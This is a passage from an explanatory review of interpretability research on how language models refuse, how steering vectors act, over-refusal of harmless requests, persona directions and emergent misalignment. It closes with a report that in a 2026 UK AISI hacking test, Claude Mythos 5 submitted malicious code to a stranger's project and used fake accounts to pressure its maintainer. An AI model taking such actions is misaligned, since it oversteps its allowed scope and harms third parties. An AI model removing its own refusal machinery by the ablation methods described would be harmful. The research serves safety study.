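Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Patching only the harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as any set of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a representation of harm that lies mostly outside its broader representation of morality.

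The evidence is still limited. A confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal included zero, though the leveling-off also appeared in each of two separate batches of pairs. In one test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so the experiment mainly measured a tendency inside the model rather than actual refusals.

The conclusion held in two of the four models tested. In one of those, GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence was only a correlation. The refusal direction lined up much better with harm than with other moral content, but no patching experiment confirmed that it depended on harm. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on moral content broadly, with a share of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment. Qwen2.5-7B fell between these patterns, and its result was unresolved.

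Removing the refusal direction in OLMo left accuracy on moral judgments almost unchanged (0.73, compared with 0.75 before). A comparable intervention in Llama lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while intervening on random directions had almost no effect. Refusal could therefore be changed largely without affecting moral judgment in OLMo but not in Llama, even though the refusal and moral judgment directions were nearly perpendicular in both models.

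Tests of GPT-OSS, which reasons in writing before it answers, also show that the decision whether to refuse can still change after the model has read the request. When its reasoning began with text arguing that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. A signal measured at the end of the prompt can therefore miss part of what determines the reply.

### A gate head and its amplifiers

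None of these directions identifies the components that turn recognition into refusal. Frank looked for those components by comparing political censorship with ordinary safety refusals. He began with four models that could all detect politically sensitive topics but answered very differently in Chinese. The table gives the most common labels from a review of 128 answers, each of which could have more than one label.

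| Model | Main kinds of answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Propaganda 94%, accurate 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda 78%, evasive 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | Accurate 88%, refusal 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Evasive 59%, accurate 34% |

Probes identified sensitive topics in all four models with 93.8 to 99.0% accuracy, even for a category of topics left out of training. The models must therefore differ in how they use this information.

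Frank then combined four tests to trace the path to refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B:

1. Direct attribution measured how strongly each attention head pushed the output toward words of refusal.
2. A directional intervention weakened the part of a head's activation that distinguished sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, and measured whether an ordinary reply became more likely.
3. Activation interchange, a form of activation patching, swapped a head's activation between a sensitive prompt and a matched ordinary one to test necessity and sufficiency.
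4. Knockout removed the most likely gate head and measured whether later heads contributed less to refusal.

A gate, in Frank's sense, is an early head that helps start the later process. Amplifiers are later heads that strengthen the signal but do little to start it on their own. In Qwen3-8B, the gate mainly attended to the sensitive words in the prompt, while the amplifiers mainly attended to formatting tokens. This fits with one head picking up the relevant content and others boosting what it writes.

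| Model | Necessity of the gate | Sufficiency of the gate | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The percentages are shares of the difference that sensitive content made to the likelihood of an ordinary reply. If that difference were 1 unit of log-probability per token, replacing the gate's activation in Qwen3-8B would recover about 0.011 units. The effect was reliable, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of the data produced one as large. But Frank tested only ten of the model's 1,152 heads by interchange, so another head could be a stronger trigger. Qwen3-8B also refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, so the measurement mostly captured a shift toward refusal that didn't appear in the reply.

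Removing the gate head had less effect on actual replies. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after Frank removed it. In a separate set of replies that people scored, refusals fell from 33 of 33 to 32. Changing ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33, so attention heads do affect refusal in this model, but control is distributed among them. In Gemma, removing a larger group of heads still left 29 of 30 refusals in place.

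Closing this gate did not stop the refusals, which suggests that refusal works more like an OR gate, where any one of several inputs is enough. Frank also describes the head as a trigger within a larger process, not a complete switch. MLPs may provide a parallel route. They accounted for about 23% of the direct push toward refusal in Qwen3-8B, but Frank did not trace what their individual neurons were doing.

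### Why another method points to the MLPs

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for refusal in the weights instead of the activations. They took two pairs of models, each with a shared architecture and one model that had gone through safety training. They copied selected weights from the safer model into the other and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

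Copying all the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying all the attention weights, on every test in both pairs. In a larger test with 100 harmful requests, one hybrid refused 61 after receiving the MLP weights and only 8 with the attention weights instead. When the researchers copied MLPs in blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 were the best block to copy first in all six searches.

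The researchers chose the 100 requests because the safer model refused all of them and the other model answered them. Copying only MLPs or only attention therefore accounts for at most 69 of the refusals in total, and at least 31 needed some combination of changes. Copying more weights didn't always produce more refusals. The best six blocks of MLPs produced 64 when copied, while all seven produced 61.

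Size may explain part of the MLPs' advantage. In Llama-3.1-8B, MLPs have about four times as many weights as attention, and in the other architecture about seven times as many. If safety training spread its changes evenly over the weights, copying the MLPs would transfer more of those changes than copying attention. Size doesn't explain why layers 8 to 11 are important, since every block of MLPs in a model is the same size.

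These findings can be consistent with Frank's because the two methods measure different things. Suppose an attention head copies a harm signal x, equal to 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, to the position where the reply begins. An MLP neuron then produces wx units of evidence for refusing. Safety training raises w from 0 to 5 but does not change the head.

| Experiment | Change in evidence for refusing |
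|---|---|
| In the safer model, replace the head's output on a harmful request with its output on a harmless one | 5 → 0 |
| Copy the head's weights into the original model | 0 → 0 |
| Copy the neuron's weights into the original model | 0 → 5 |

Patching correctly identifies the head as part of the route, and copying weights correctly identifies the neuron as the part that training changed. In this example, the head existed before the model could refuse, much as the signal for backtracking existed in Llama's base model. Zong and colleagues say that their experiments show where safety-related information is stored, not how the model computes a refusal.

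Even two measurements of the same model can disagree. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct attribution showed almost no role for attention in refusal. Kompella and Mahajan then used gradients, which estimate a component's total effect, including effects that pass through later layers. They found an attention block that opposed refusal about as strongly as the main expert block supported it (−10.2 and +10.2).

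Weakening a block that opposes a control signal may sometimes work better than strengthening the signal itself. In Sarvam-30B, halving the output of an attention block that opposed refusal made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and raised perplexity by only 9%. Doubling the output of the expert block that supported refusal more than doubled perplexity and produced garbled text instead of clean refusals.

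In Reblitz-Richardson's analysis of OLMo, MLPs contributed 38% of the refusal signal at the point of decision. The strongest attention head contributed 11.7% of the effect specific to refusal, and it took 67 heads to account for 80% of that effect. This is further evidence against a single refusal component, although many components can still write along a single direction.

### Declining because the answer is unknown

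Models also decline when they don't know something. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a circuit for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks about a person, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball because his name activates these familiarity features. An invented name doesn't activate them, so the model declines.

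When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features for the invented name, the model claimed that this person played chess. The activation removed the refusal without supplying a fact. This fits the definition of a control signal well, because the same familiarity signal can permit many different answers, whose content has to come from elsewhere. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found comparable features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2, which they could also use to cause refusals or invented answers.

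A model's familiarity with a subject is only a rough guide to what it knows about it. Claude recognized the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but when asked for one of his papers, it named a famous paper by other people. The researchers suggest that recognizing the name suppressed the default refusal even though Claude didn't know the specific fact.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of refusal shares a mechanism with safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. In each set, one question had no knowable answer, another was unsafe to answer, and each had a matched version that the model could answer. For example, the unknowable question might be about finding the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and the unsafe one about finding a real person's private number.

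For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference between the declined questions and their answerable versions. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. If two vectors of length one have a cosine c, each can be split into a part along their shared middle direction and a perpendicular part:

shared part = √((1 + c)/2), separate part = √((1 − c)/2)

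With c = 0.75, these lengths are about 0.94 and 0.35. Most of each direction is shared, but a substantial part is not.

Similar wording could explain part of the similarity, since both kinds of refusal often begin with an apology. But the similarity was greatest in the first half of the network, well before the layers that determine wording. The test set may also exaggerate the similarity because it includes only questions that all six models declined, which leaves out uncertain cases where the two mechanisms might behave differently.

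A probe trained to detect safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues take this as a sign that safety refusals rely more on the shared mechanism. But the second probe may have learned to detect invented names, which would work very well on knowledge refusals and hardly at all on safety refusals.

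The directions for knowledge and safety refusals diverged sharply in the last layers, where the knowledge direction favored words such as "based" and "presently" and the safety direction favored "legal" and "privacy". Adding either full direction generally made models decline more often. In a matched pair of questions, adding only the part of a direction not shared with the other changed the reasons the model gave. The researchers conclude that a model first commits to declining and later specifies why. Khindkar and Povarova likewise found that steering can change the stated reason for a refusal while the model continues to decline.

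The known-entity circuit suggests how both kinds of refusal could reach the same stage. Recognizing a familiar name would lower the tendency to decline, and recognizing harm would raise it. No experiment has tested this combined account in a single model, and the evidence comes from different models and methods. If this account is right, reducing safety refusals through the shared stage could also make a model answer more often when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

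### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is a useful test of selectivity because a selective intervention should correct these mistakes while leaving proper refusals in place. The model may mistake the request for a harmful one, or it may recognize that the request is harmless and decline anyway, as Zhao and colleagues observed. Correcting the path from recognition to refusal would help only in the second case.

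Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a violent sentence or identifying its sentiment. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average direction for over-refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for proper refusal. Within each task, the representations of over-refused requests remained close to those of requests that the model answered.

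Maskey and colleagues found that intervening on the general refusal direction reduced proper refusals more than over-refusals, whereas a selective correction should do the reverse. Interventions designed for each task eliminated over-refusal and reduced proper refusals less. Over-refusal also varied along more dimensions than proper refusal. This could be partly because the examples came from several tasks, which would add variety even if the mechanism for declining were simple.

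The weight-copying experiments had a similar problem. The MLP weights that made one hybrid refuse 61 of 100 harmful requests also made it refuse 33 of 100 harmless ones. Copying attention weights caused only 2 mistaken refusals, but it also transferred few proper ones. Selecting which MLPs to copy helped somewhat. In one smaller test, copying six MLP blocks led to refusals of 24 of 30 harmful requests and 9 of 30 harmless ones, compared with 19 and 11 when Zong and colleagues copied all seven. The second pair of models made fewer mistakes, so the overlap between proper and mistaken refusals may depend on the model's training.

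Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, looked for the source of over-refusal in attention. Their example is a request to kill a background process on a computer, where "process" shows that "kill" is harmless. In such prompts, the models generally attended less to the noun than in plainly safe or unsafe ones. But simply increasing attention to the noun did not fix the problem. The researchers proposed that a small set of attention heads does attend to the harmless noun but wrongly associates it with refusal.

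An attention head's QK circuit determines where it reads, and its OV circuit determines what it writes. If a head reads the right word but writes a signal for declining, changing where it reads won't fix the problem. The researchers therefore reduced these heads' outputs, but only when the start of the reply leaned toward refusal. They also combined the result with a second set of predictions meant to preserve safety. The table compares their method with standard safety tuning, and higher scores are better on every test.

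| Test | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, new method | Qwen2.5-7B, standard | Qwen2.5-7B, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmless requests (XSTest) | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Answering harmless requests (OR-Bench) | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Difficult science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

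The method corrected many more mistakes than it introduced, and general knowledge barely changed. But safety fell by three points in both models, and Llama lost six points on difficult science questions. Wang and colleagues combined two interventions, so these scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the selected heads.

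## Steering vectors: how they act and how selective they are

Wang and colleagues corrected over-refusal by adjusting the outputs of selected attention heads. A steering vector is less selective because it changes the residual stream itself, which can affect every later component. The vector acts as a control signal if it changes how later layers process the prompt, so that its effect varies with the input. But it may only add the same content to the stream every time.

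### The route a refusal vector takes

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng and colleagues traced the effects of adding a refusal vector. They ran each prompt with and without the vector, so any difference between the runs was due to it. They then estimated how much each connection (the path from one component's output to a later component's input) contributed to the difference. Finally, they let the vector affect only the most important connections and reset all the others to their unsteered values.

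About 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen3-8B were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect on the choice of the next token. In Gemma and Llama, the researchers also compared three refusal vectors, one from difference-in-means, one from training that made refusals more likely, and one from training that favored refusals over answers. These vectors pointed in quite different directions (cosines of 0.10 to 0.42), but their circuits shared roughly 90% or more of their connections. Each circuit also reproduced most of the effect of the other vectors, whereas random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

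This suggests that the vectors use a route that already exists in the model. But random circuits are a weak comparison, because most connections in a large network have little effect on any particular output. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal. A circuit for steering something else at the same layer, such as politeness, would be a more informative comparison. If that circuit overlapped just as much, the shared route might be a general path to the output rather than one specific to refusal.

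### What attention contributes

A control signal could work by changing which positions the attention heads read, as the gates in Traylor's small model did. To test whether refusal steering works this way, Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights. For each new token, they ran the model without steering, saved the attention weights, then reused them in a run with steering. In another test, they froze the attention values, the information a head reads from each position. They also subtracted the steering vector only from the inputs to the values, or only from the inputs to the MLPs.

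The table shows how often the steered models still answered harmless requests. Without steering, they answered at least 99% of them.

| Intervention on the steered model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Attention weights frozen | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Attention values frozen | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| Vector subtracted from inputs to the values | 35% | 89% | 19% |
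| Vector subtracted from inputs to the MLPs | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Most refusals persisted when the attention weights were frozen, so this vector needs to change the information the heads retrieve, but not which positions they attend to. The size of the larger effects is less certain, because the researchers counted any reply without a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as an answer, which would include garbled text.

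Some algebra explains part of the result. Before each attention block, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it entry by entry by a learned list of weights, γ. Suppose a head gives position j the attention weight Aⱼ, and its OV circuit multiplies whatever it reads by the matrix W. After someone adds αs at every position, the head writes

Σⱼ Aⱼcⱼ W(γ ⊙ hⱼ) + α(Σⱼ Aⱼcⱼ) W(γ ⊙ s)

where cⱼ is the rescaling factor at position j. Cheng and colleagues call W(γ ⊙ s) the head's steering value vector. It has the same direction for every prompt, and the prompt affects only its size.

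In the "Nobel Peace" example, the head originally wrote (2.64, 0.12). If its OV circuit converts the steering vector into (0, 2), and we ignore the rescaling, the head now writes (2.64, 2.12). If the two attention weights are swapped, it writes (0.36, 2.88) instead of (0.36, 0.88). The steering vector adds (0, 2) in both cases because it is present at every position the head reads.

Freezing the attention weights therefore couldn't remove this contribution. If the model itself wrote a signal at a single token, a head would have to attend to that token to receive it. The experiment is evidence against gating through changes in attention weights in this kind of steering, but it is weaker evidence about how models route refusal without steering.

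Steering value vectors also show what the heads write in response to steering. The researchers converted them into token scores, as Todd and colleagues did with function vectors. One of the trained vectors for Gemma favored meaningless tokens such as "httphttps", but a head in layer 16 converted it into a vector that favored "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The same head produced words of this kind for all three refusal vectors. The researchers picked these words from each list of the top 20, so the full lists are less consistent. Even so, this part of the effect looks more like inserting content than controlling behavior, because the heads add something close to the idea of prohibition whatever the user asked.

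### Could the MLPs act as gates?

MLP neurons are nonlinear, so a steering vector could make them more sensitive to the prompt, as the control input does to the units in the Stroop model. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an approximation for small added vectors. If neuron i has the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ, adding s to the stream changes the MLP's output by about

Σᵢ σ′(kᵢ·h)(kᵢ·s) vᵢ

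Here σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function at the neuron's current input. The prompt determines h, so the same vector can have a large effect through a neuron on one prompt and almost none on another.

Gated MLPs make it even easier for a steering vector to amplify content without favoring either answer. Suppose a neuron multiplies a content reading of 5 by a logistic gate whose input is −2. The gate's value is 0.12, so the neuron's activity is 0.6. If steering adds 4 to the gate's input, the gate's value rises to 0.88 and the activity to 4.4. With a content reading of −5, the same steering would change the activity from −0.6 to −4.4.

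The table is consistent with this, since subtracting the vector from the MLPs' inputs restored many answers in every model. But it is also consistent with a constant push through the MLPs. Distinguishing the two would require measuring how individual neurons respond to steering on different prompts, which Cheng and colleagues did not do.

### Steering the queries

Steering can also change attention directly if researchers add the vector to a head's queries. A query is the vector that the QK circuit compares with the key at each position. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, explain why the effect depends on differences between keys. Adding λr to a query q gives position j the score

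(q·kⱼ + λ r·kⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of entries in the query. Softmax ignores any amount that is the same for every position. In the Nobel example, raising both scores by 2 leaves the weights at 0.88 and 0.12, while raising only the score for "Peace" by 2 makes both weights 0.5.

For a single head, this comes close to pure control because it changes only where the head reads, but it severely harmed general ability. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The corrigibility score, from 1 to 4, measures how much the model's answers favor accepting correction by people, and the other columns give test scores out of 100.

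| Method | Corrigibility | Truthfulness | Science questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Residual stream | 2.79 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Queries | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Queries, with harmful parts removed | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention. Query steering moved attention from these to less relevant ones. In one math problem, the steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although it was in the prompt. To correct this, Luo and colleagues removed only the parts of the steering vector that shifted attention away from the important tokens. This restored most of the lost ability with almost no loss of steering (last row).

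They couldn't remove every shift in attention, because projecting out directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering effect. Query steering therefore depends on some rerouting of attention, and the harm comes from a particular kind of rerouting.

Residual-stream steering reduced the math score even further, so rerouting can't be the only way steering does harm. The scores also exaggerate the harm from moderate steering, because Luo and colleagues tested general ability at the strength that produced the most of each target behavior.

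### Editing a state or pushing an answer

A steering vector can make a model produce the right answer without starting the computation that normally leads to it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked for this difference by first building a case where they knew the computation. They trained language models with 7 billion weights on a puzzle where the model reads a series of moves and writes the resulting state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves.

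They then changed the internal representation of the bit that the model had just written, without changing the text. If later layers used this representation as the current state, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of test cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edit but changed the next move, the result usually changed to match the new move. The edit had replaced some content while the model kept applying the same rule.

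A function vector should do the reverse, changing the rule but not the input. To test this, Shih and colleagues used prompts with shuffled examples and looked for the model's own task signal. The tasks were putting verbs into the past tense for a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish for a Llama model. As a reference, they copied the last token's activations from a correct prompt into the shuffled one, at a chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives the effect of each one-layer intervention as a share of the reference effect.

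| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add another direction at the same full strength | 17.5 to 66.5% | −31.6 to 8.5% |

In Qwen, the effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on the shuffled and correct prompts, and in Llama they were 26 times as long, so they did not recreate the state that the model reaches when it performs the task. The Qwen vectors weren't specific either, because three of the four comparison directions, including the function vector for a different task, worked at least as well.

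In another test, which comes closer to separating control from content, the researchers kept the task but changed which labels stood for the answers. The unedited models used the new labels, but the vectors' effect did not reverse to match, and part of it remained tied to particular words. A signal that selected only the task should have worked with either set of labels.

These results cover one task and one layer in each model, and Shih and colleagues chose both because steering worked well there. A natural signal spread over several layers or tokens would also fail the one-layer copying test. In GPT-J, Todd's antonym vector produced a different right answer for each word, which a push toward fixed words can't explain. So some function vectors do act as control signals, but an increase in correct answers is not enough to identify them.

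*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues more generally that steering is unnatural. It proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt produces. But prompts are discrete and activation space is continuous, so even a tiny random nudge would almost always have the same result. How far steering moves the model is more informative than whether the activation has an exact match, so the factors of 77 and 26 are more worrying than this proof.

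### Reading the vector before the behavior starts

Researchers often build a steering vector from text that already shows the target behavior, such as replies full of emoji. Because the behavior has already begun in such text, the model may no longer need a signal to start it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran et al., 2026) compared vectors taken from different points in the text, using three models. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that requested the behavior succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over a reply showing the behavior.

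On tasks such as giving antonyms, activations from just before the answer also produced far better vectors than activations from text that included the answer. This is consistent with the idea that the useful part represents what the model is about to do.

However, preparing to do something can also involve content. In one prompt used to make a model mention dogs, the reply breaks off after "I feel less stressed with my". The activation there must already favor "dog", because that is the next word. The antonym results are better evidence of control, because the answers differ between word pairs and should mostly cancel in the average.

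Vectors taken from before the behavior starts also contain unrelated information from the prompt. To remove it, Ye and colleagues ran the end of each prompt without the instruction or examples that called for the behavior, then subtracted the resulting activation. For vectors built from simple averages in Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate to 86.3%, from 60.1% with an ordinary contrast. The absolute values of all these figures are optimistic because they come from the best layer and strength found in a search, but a check on held-out questions also favored vectors from before the behavior starts.

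### Side effects on other behaviors

A selective vector would change the intended behavior and little else. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 67 behaviors in three models. They steered each behavior at five strengths while the model answered up to 96 prompts, ranging from fixing code to consoling an angry customer. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviors.

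Steering one behavior reliably changed another in 33 to 50% of pairs of behaviors, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each vector. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of steering strengths, but random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. Some vectors had many more side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering how much initiative the model took affected 36 other behaviors, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected only 9.

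Some of these effects follow from the meanings of the behaviors; for example, a model can hardly become more thorough without explaining more. A single pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. But roughly half of the reliable effects stayed much the same after the researchers removed this pattern, so length and detail don't fully explain them.

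Researchers sometimes check for side effects by measuring the cosine between two steering vectors. Across three models, cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often depend on which of the two behaviors is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When two behaviors affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases.

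The MLP that adds half of r to v shows how such an asymmetry can start, since raising r also raises v but not the reverse. To capture this, Ong and colleagues used only unsteered runs to model how a vector changes as it passes through the layers. Their method correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of the cases it flagged as major side effects. They also found that a vector could affect refusals even if it had a low cosine with the refusal direction.

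Steering can have beneficial side effects, but the largest side effects tend to be harmful. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 changes in measures that the steering was not meant to affect, and classed 515 as harmful, 343 as beneficial and 132 as zero. The harmful changes made up 52% of the total but 84.3% of the sum of squared changes, so they were larger on average.

Steering does not erase stored knowledge, because the weights stay the same. The model that missed the price of the pizza had the price in its prompt but failed to use it. Steering can therefore fail as a selective form of control by disrupting access to stored content that remains intact.

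### Where steering works and where it doesn't

Some behaviors hardly respond to steering. Ong and colleagues tried to steer 67 behaviors, and only 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model, moved reliably in the intended direction. The side effects were fairly consistent across prompts. Results from two separate halves of the prompts correlated at 0.73 to 0.86.

Results vary more across models. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families. They also tested task vectors, a related method that copies a whole activation from a prompt with examples into a prompt without examples. The table shows how often each method reached a given share of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in the prompt.

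| Method | At least 50% of that accuracy | At least 90% of that accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of cases | 20% of cases |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% of cases | 52% of cases |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% of cases | 35% of cases |

Todd and colleagues needed only 10 heads in GPT-J to build a working vector. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads. If selecting a task takes half the heads, it makes little sense to describe them as a separate control component. These tests don't cover the difference-in-means vectors that researchers usually use for refusal or character traits.

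The level of detail in the instruction also matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with three levels of instruction. The broadest might ask the model to express enthusiasm, the next to do so in a particular way, such as by celebrating, and the most specific to include the word "hooray". The scores below are averages for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines success at the target, fluency and following the user's request.

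| Method | What to express | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| Trained steering vector | 2.94 | 1.72 |

Prompting the model in words scored around 3.0 at every level. The trained vectors got the model to use particular words some of the time. This suggests that steering vectors can carry specific content as well as general settings, but that subtracting averages is a poor way to find vectors that carry such content.

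Prompting also tends to beat steering on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very specific. On their own benchmark, steering could match or beat prompting for the broadest targets. Stronger steering usually made the target clearer in the output up to a point, but beyond that it made the models less fluent and worse at following the request.

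### Character traits

A trait such as being flattering or calm resembles a control setting because it affects replies on almost any subject, but imitating a pirate also requires knowing what pirates say and want. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) described "persona vectors", directions that govern such traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) note that further training can move a model along these directions, often in unexpected ways.

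Emergent misalignment is an extreme case. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers at OpenAI then used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after this kind of training. They found several features that represented misaligned personas, and the one they called the toxic persona feature controlled the effect most strongly. Training on one narrow task changed much of the model's other behavior, which suggests a shared setting. But in ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it also seems to represent what such characters are like.

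Lu and colleagues mapped a wider range of personas. They had three chat models with 27 to 70 billion weights answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles that resemble an AI assistant.

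The Assistant Axis is the average activation in the model's default persona minus the average across the roles. Steering slightly away from the assistant made models more willing to take on a role completely and stop identifying as an AI. Steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style whatever role the prompt assigned. At that strength, the vector adds a manner of speaking as well as loosening the default persona.

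Some of this structure seems to predate safety training. When Lu and colleagues fed the chat model's replies to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found almost the same main directions as in the chat model. In base models, the axis promoted helpful human roles, such as coaches and consultants, and inhibited spiritual ones. The assistant may therefore draw on characters that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

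The axis also helped to predict when a model would slip out of its usual persona. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept models close to the assistant. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, made them drift away and sometimes give harmful replies. To limit the drift, the researchers used a conditional form of steering called activation capping. If v is the axis as a vector of length one and τ is a minimum value, the rule is

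h ← h + max(0, τ − v·h) v

With τ = 3, an activation that measures 1 along the axis moves up to 3, and one that measures 5 stays the same. An ordinary steering vector would change both. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies without degrading the models' abilities, which makes it one of the more selective interventions on a trait.

This selectivity depends on setting τ correctly. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set on English conversations do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal activations in another language fall below the English minimum, capping would alter ordinary replies as well as harmful ones.

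The evidence supports treating a persona as a setting for some questions and as content for others. In ordinary chat replies, the directions that distinguish personas accounted for 19 to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the reply's subject and phrasing, so a persona can change while most of the information about the subject stays the same. But the persona supplies the answer to questions such as "Who are you?" and "What is your name?", which Lu and colleagues used to measure how fully models took on a role.

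A harder case is a persona that should lack some of the model's knowledge. Suppose someone steers a model toward the role of a medieval monk and asks how a telephone works. If the model gives no explanation, the vector may have only suppressed the answer, or it may have disrupted recall. As with the stroke patients, a hint could help distinguish these possibilities. If the model explains telephones after being told it may step out of character, with the steering still applied, the vector had only suppressed the answer.

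## Should oversight target control or knowledge?

Whether a steering vector has suppressed an answer or destroyed the knowledge behind it hardly matters when the question is how a telephone works. When the question is how to make a virus spread more easily, it determines what protection is left once someone removes the vector. The people who oversee AI systems can monitor and adjust whatever selects a model's behavior, or they can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. The argument for concentrating on control has four premises:

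1. What a model knows does not settle what it does.
2. Much knowledge has both good and bad uses, so removing it sacrifices the good ones.
3. Researchers can find the machinery that selects a model's conduct and read its state.
4. They can change this machinery without damaging what the model knows.

If all four hold, the argument goes, oversight should watch and adjust the control machinery and leave knowledge alone.

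### A model that attacked people it described as real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI disclosed the following month that in 10 of these runs, a model acted against real people or organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and that Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

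According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

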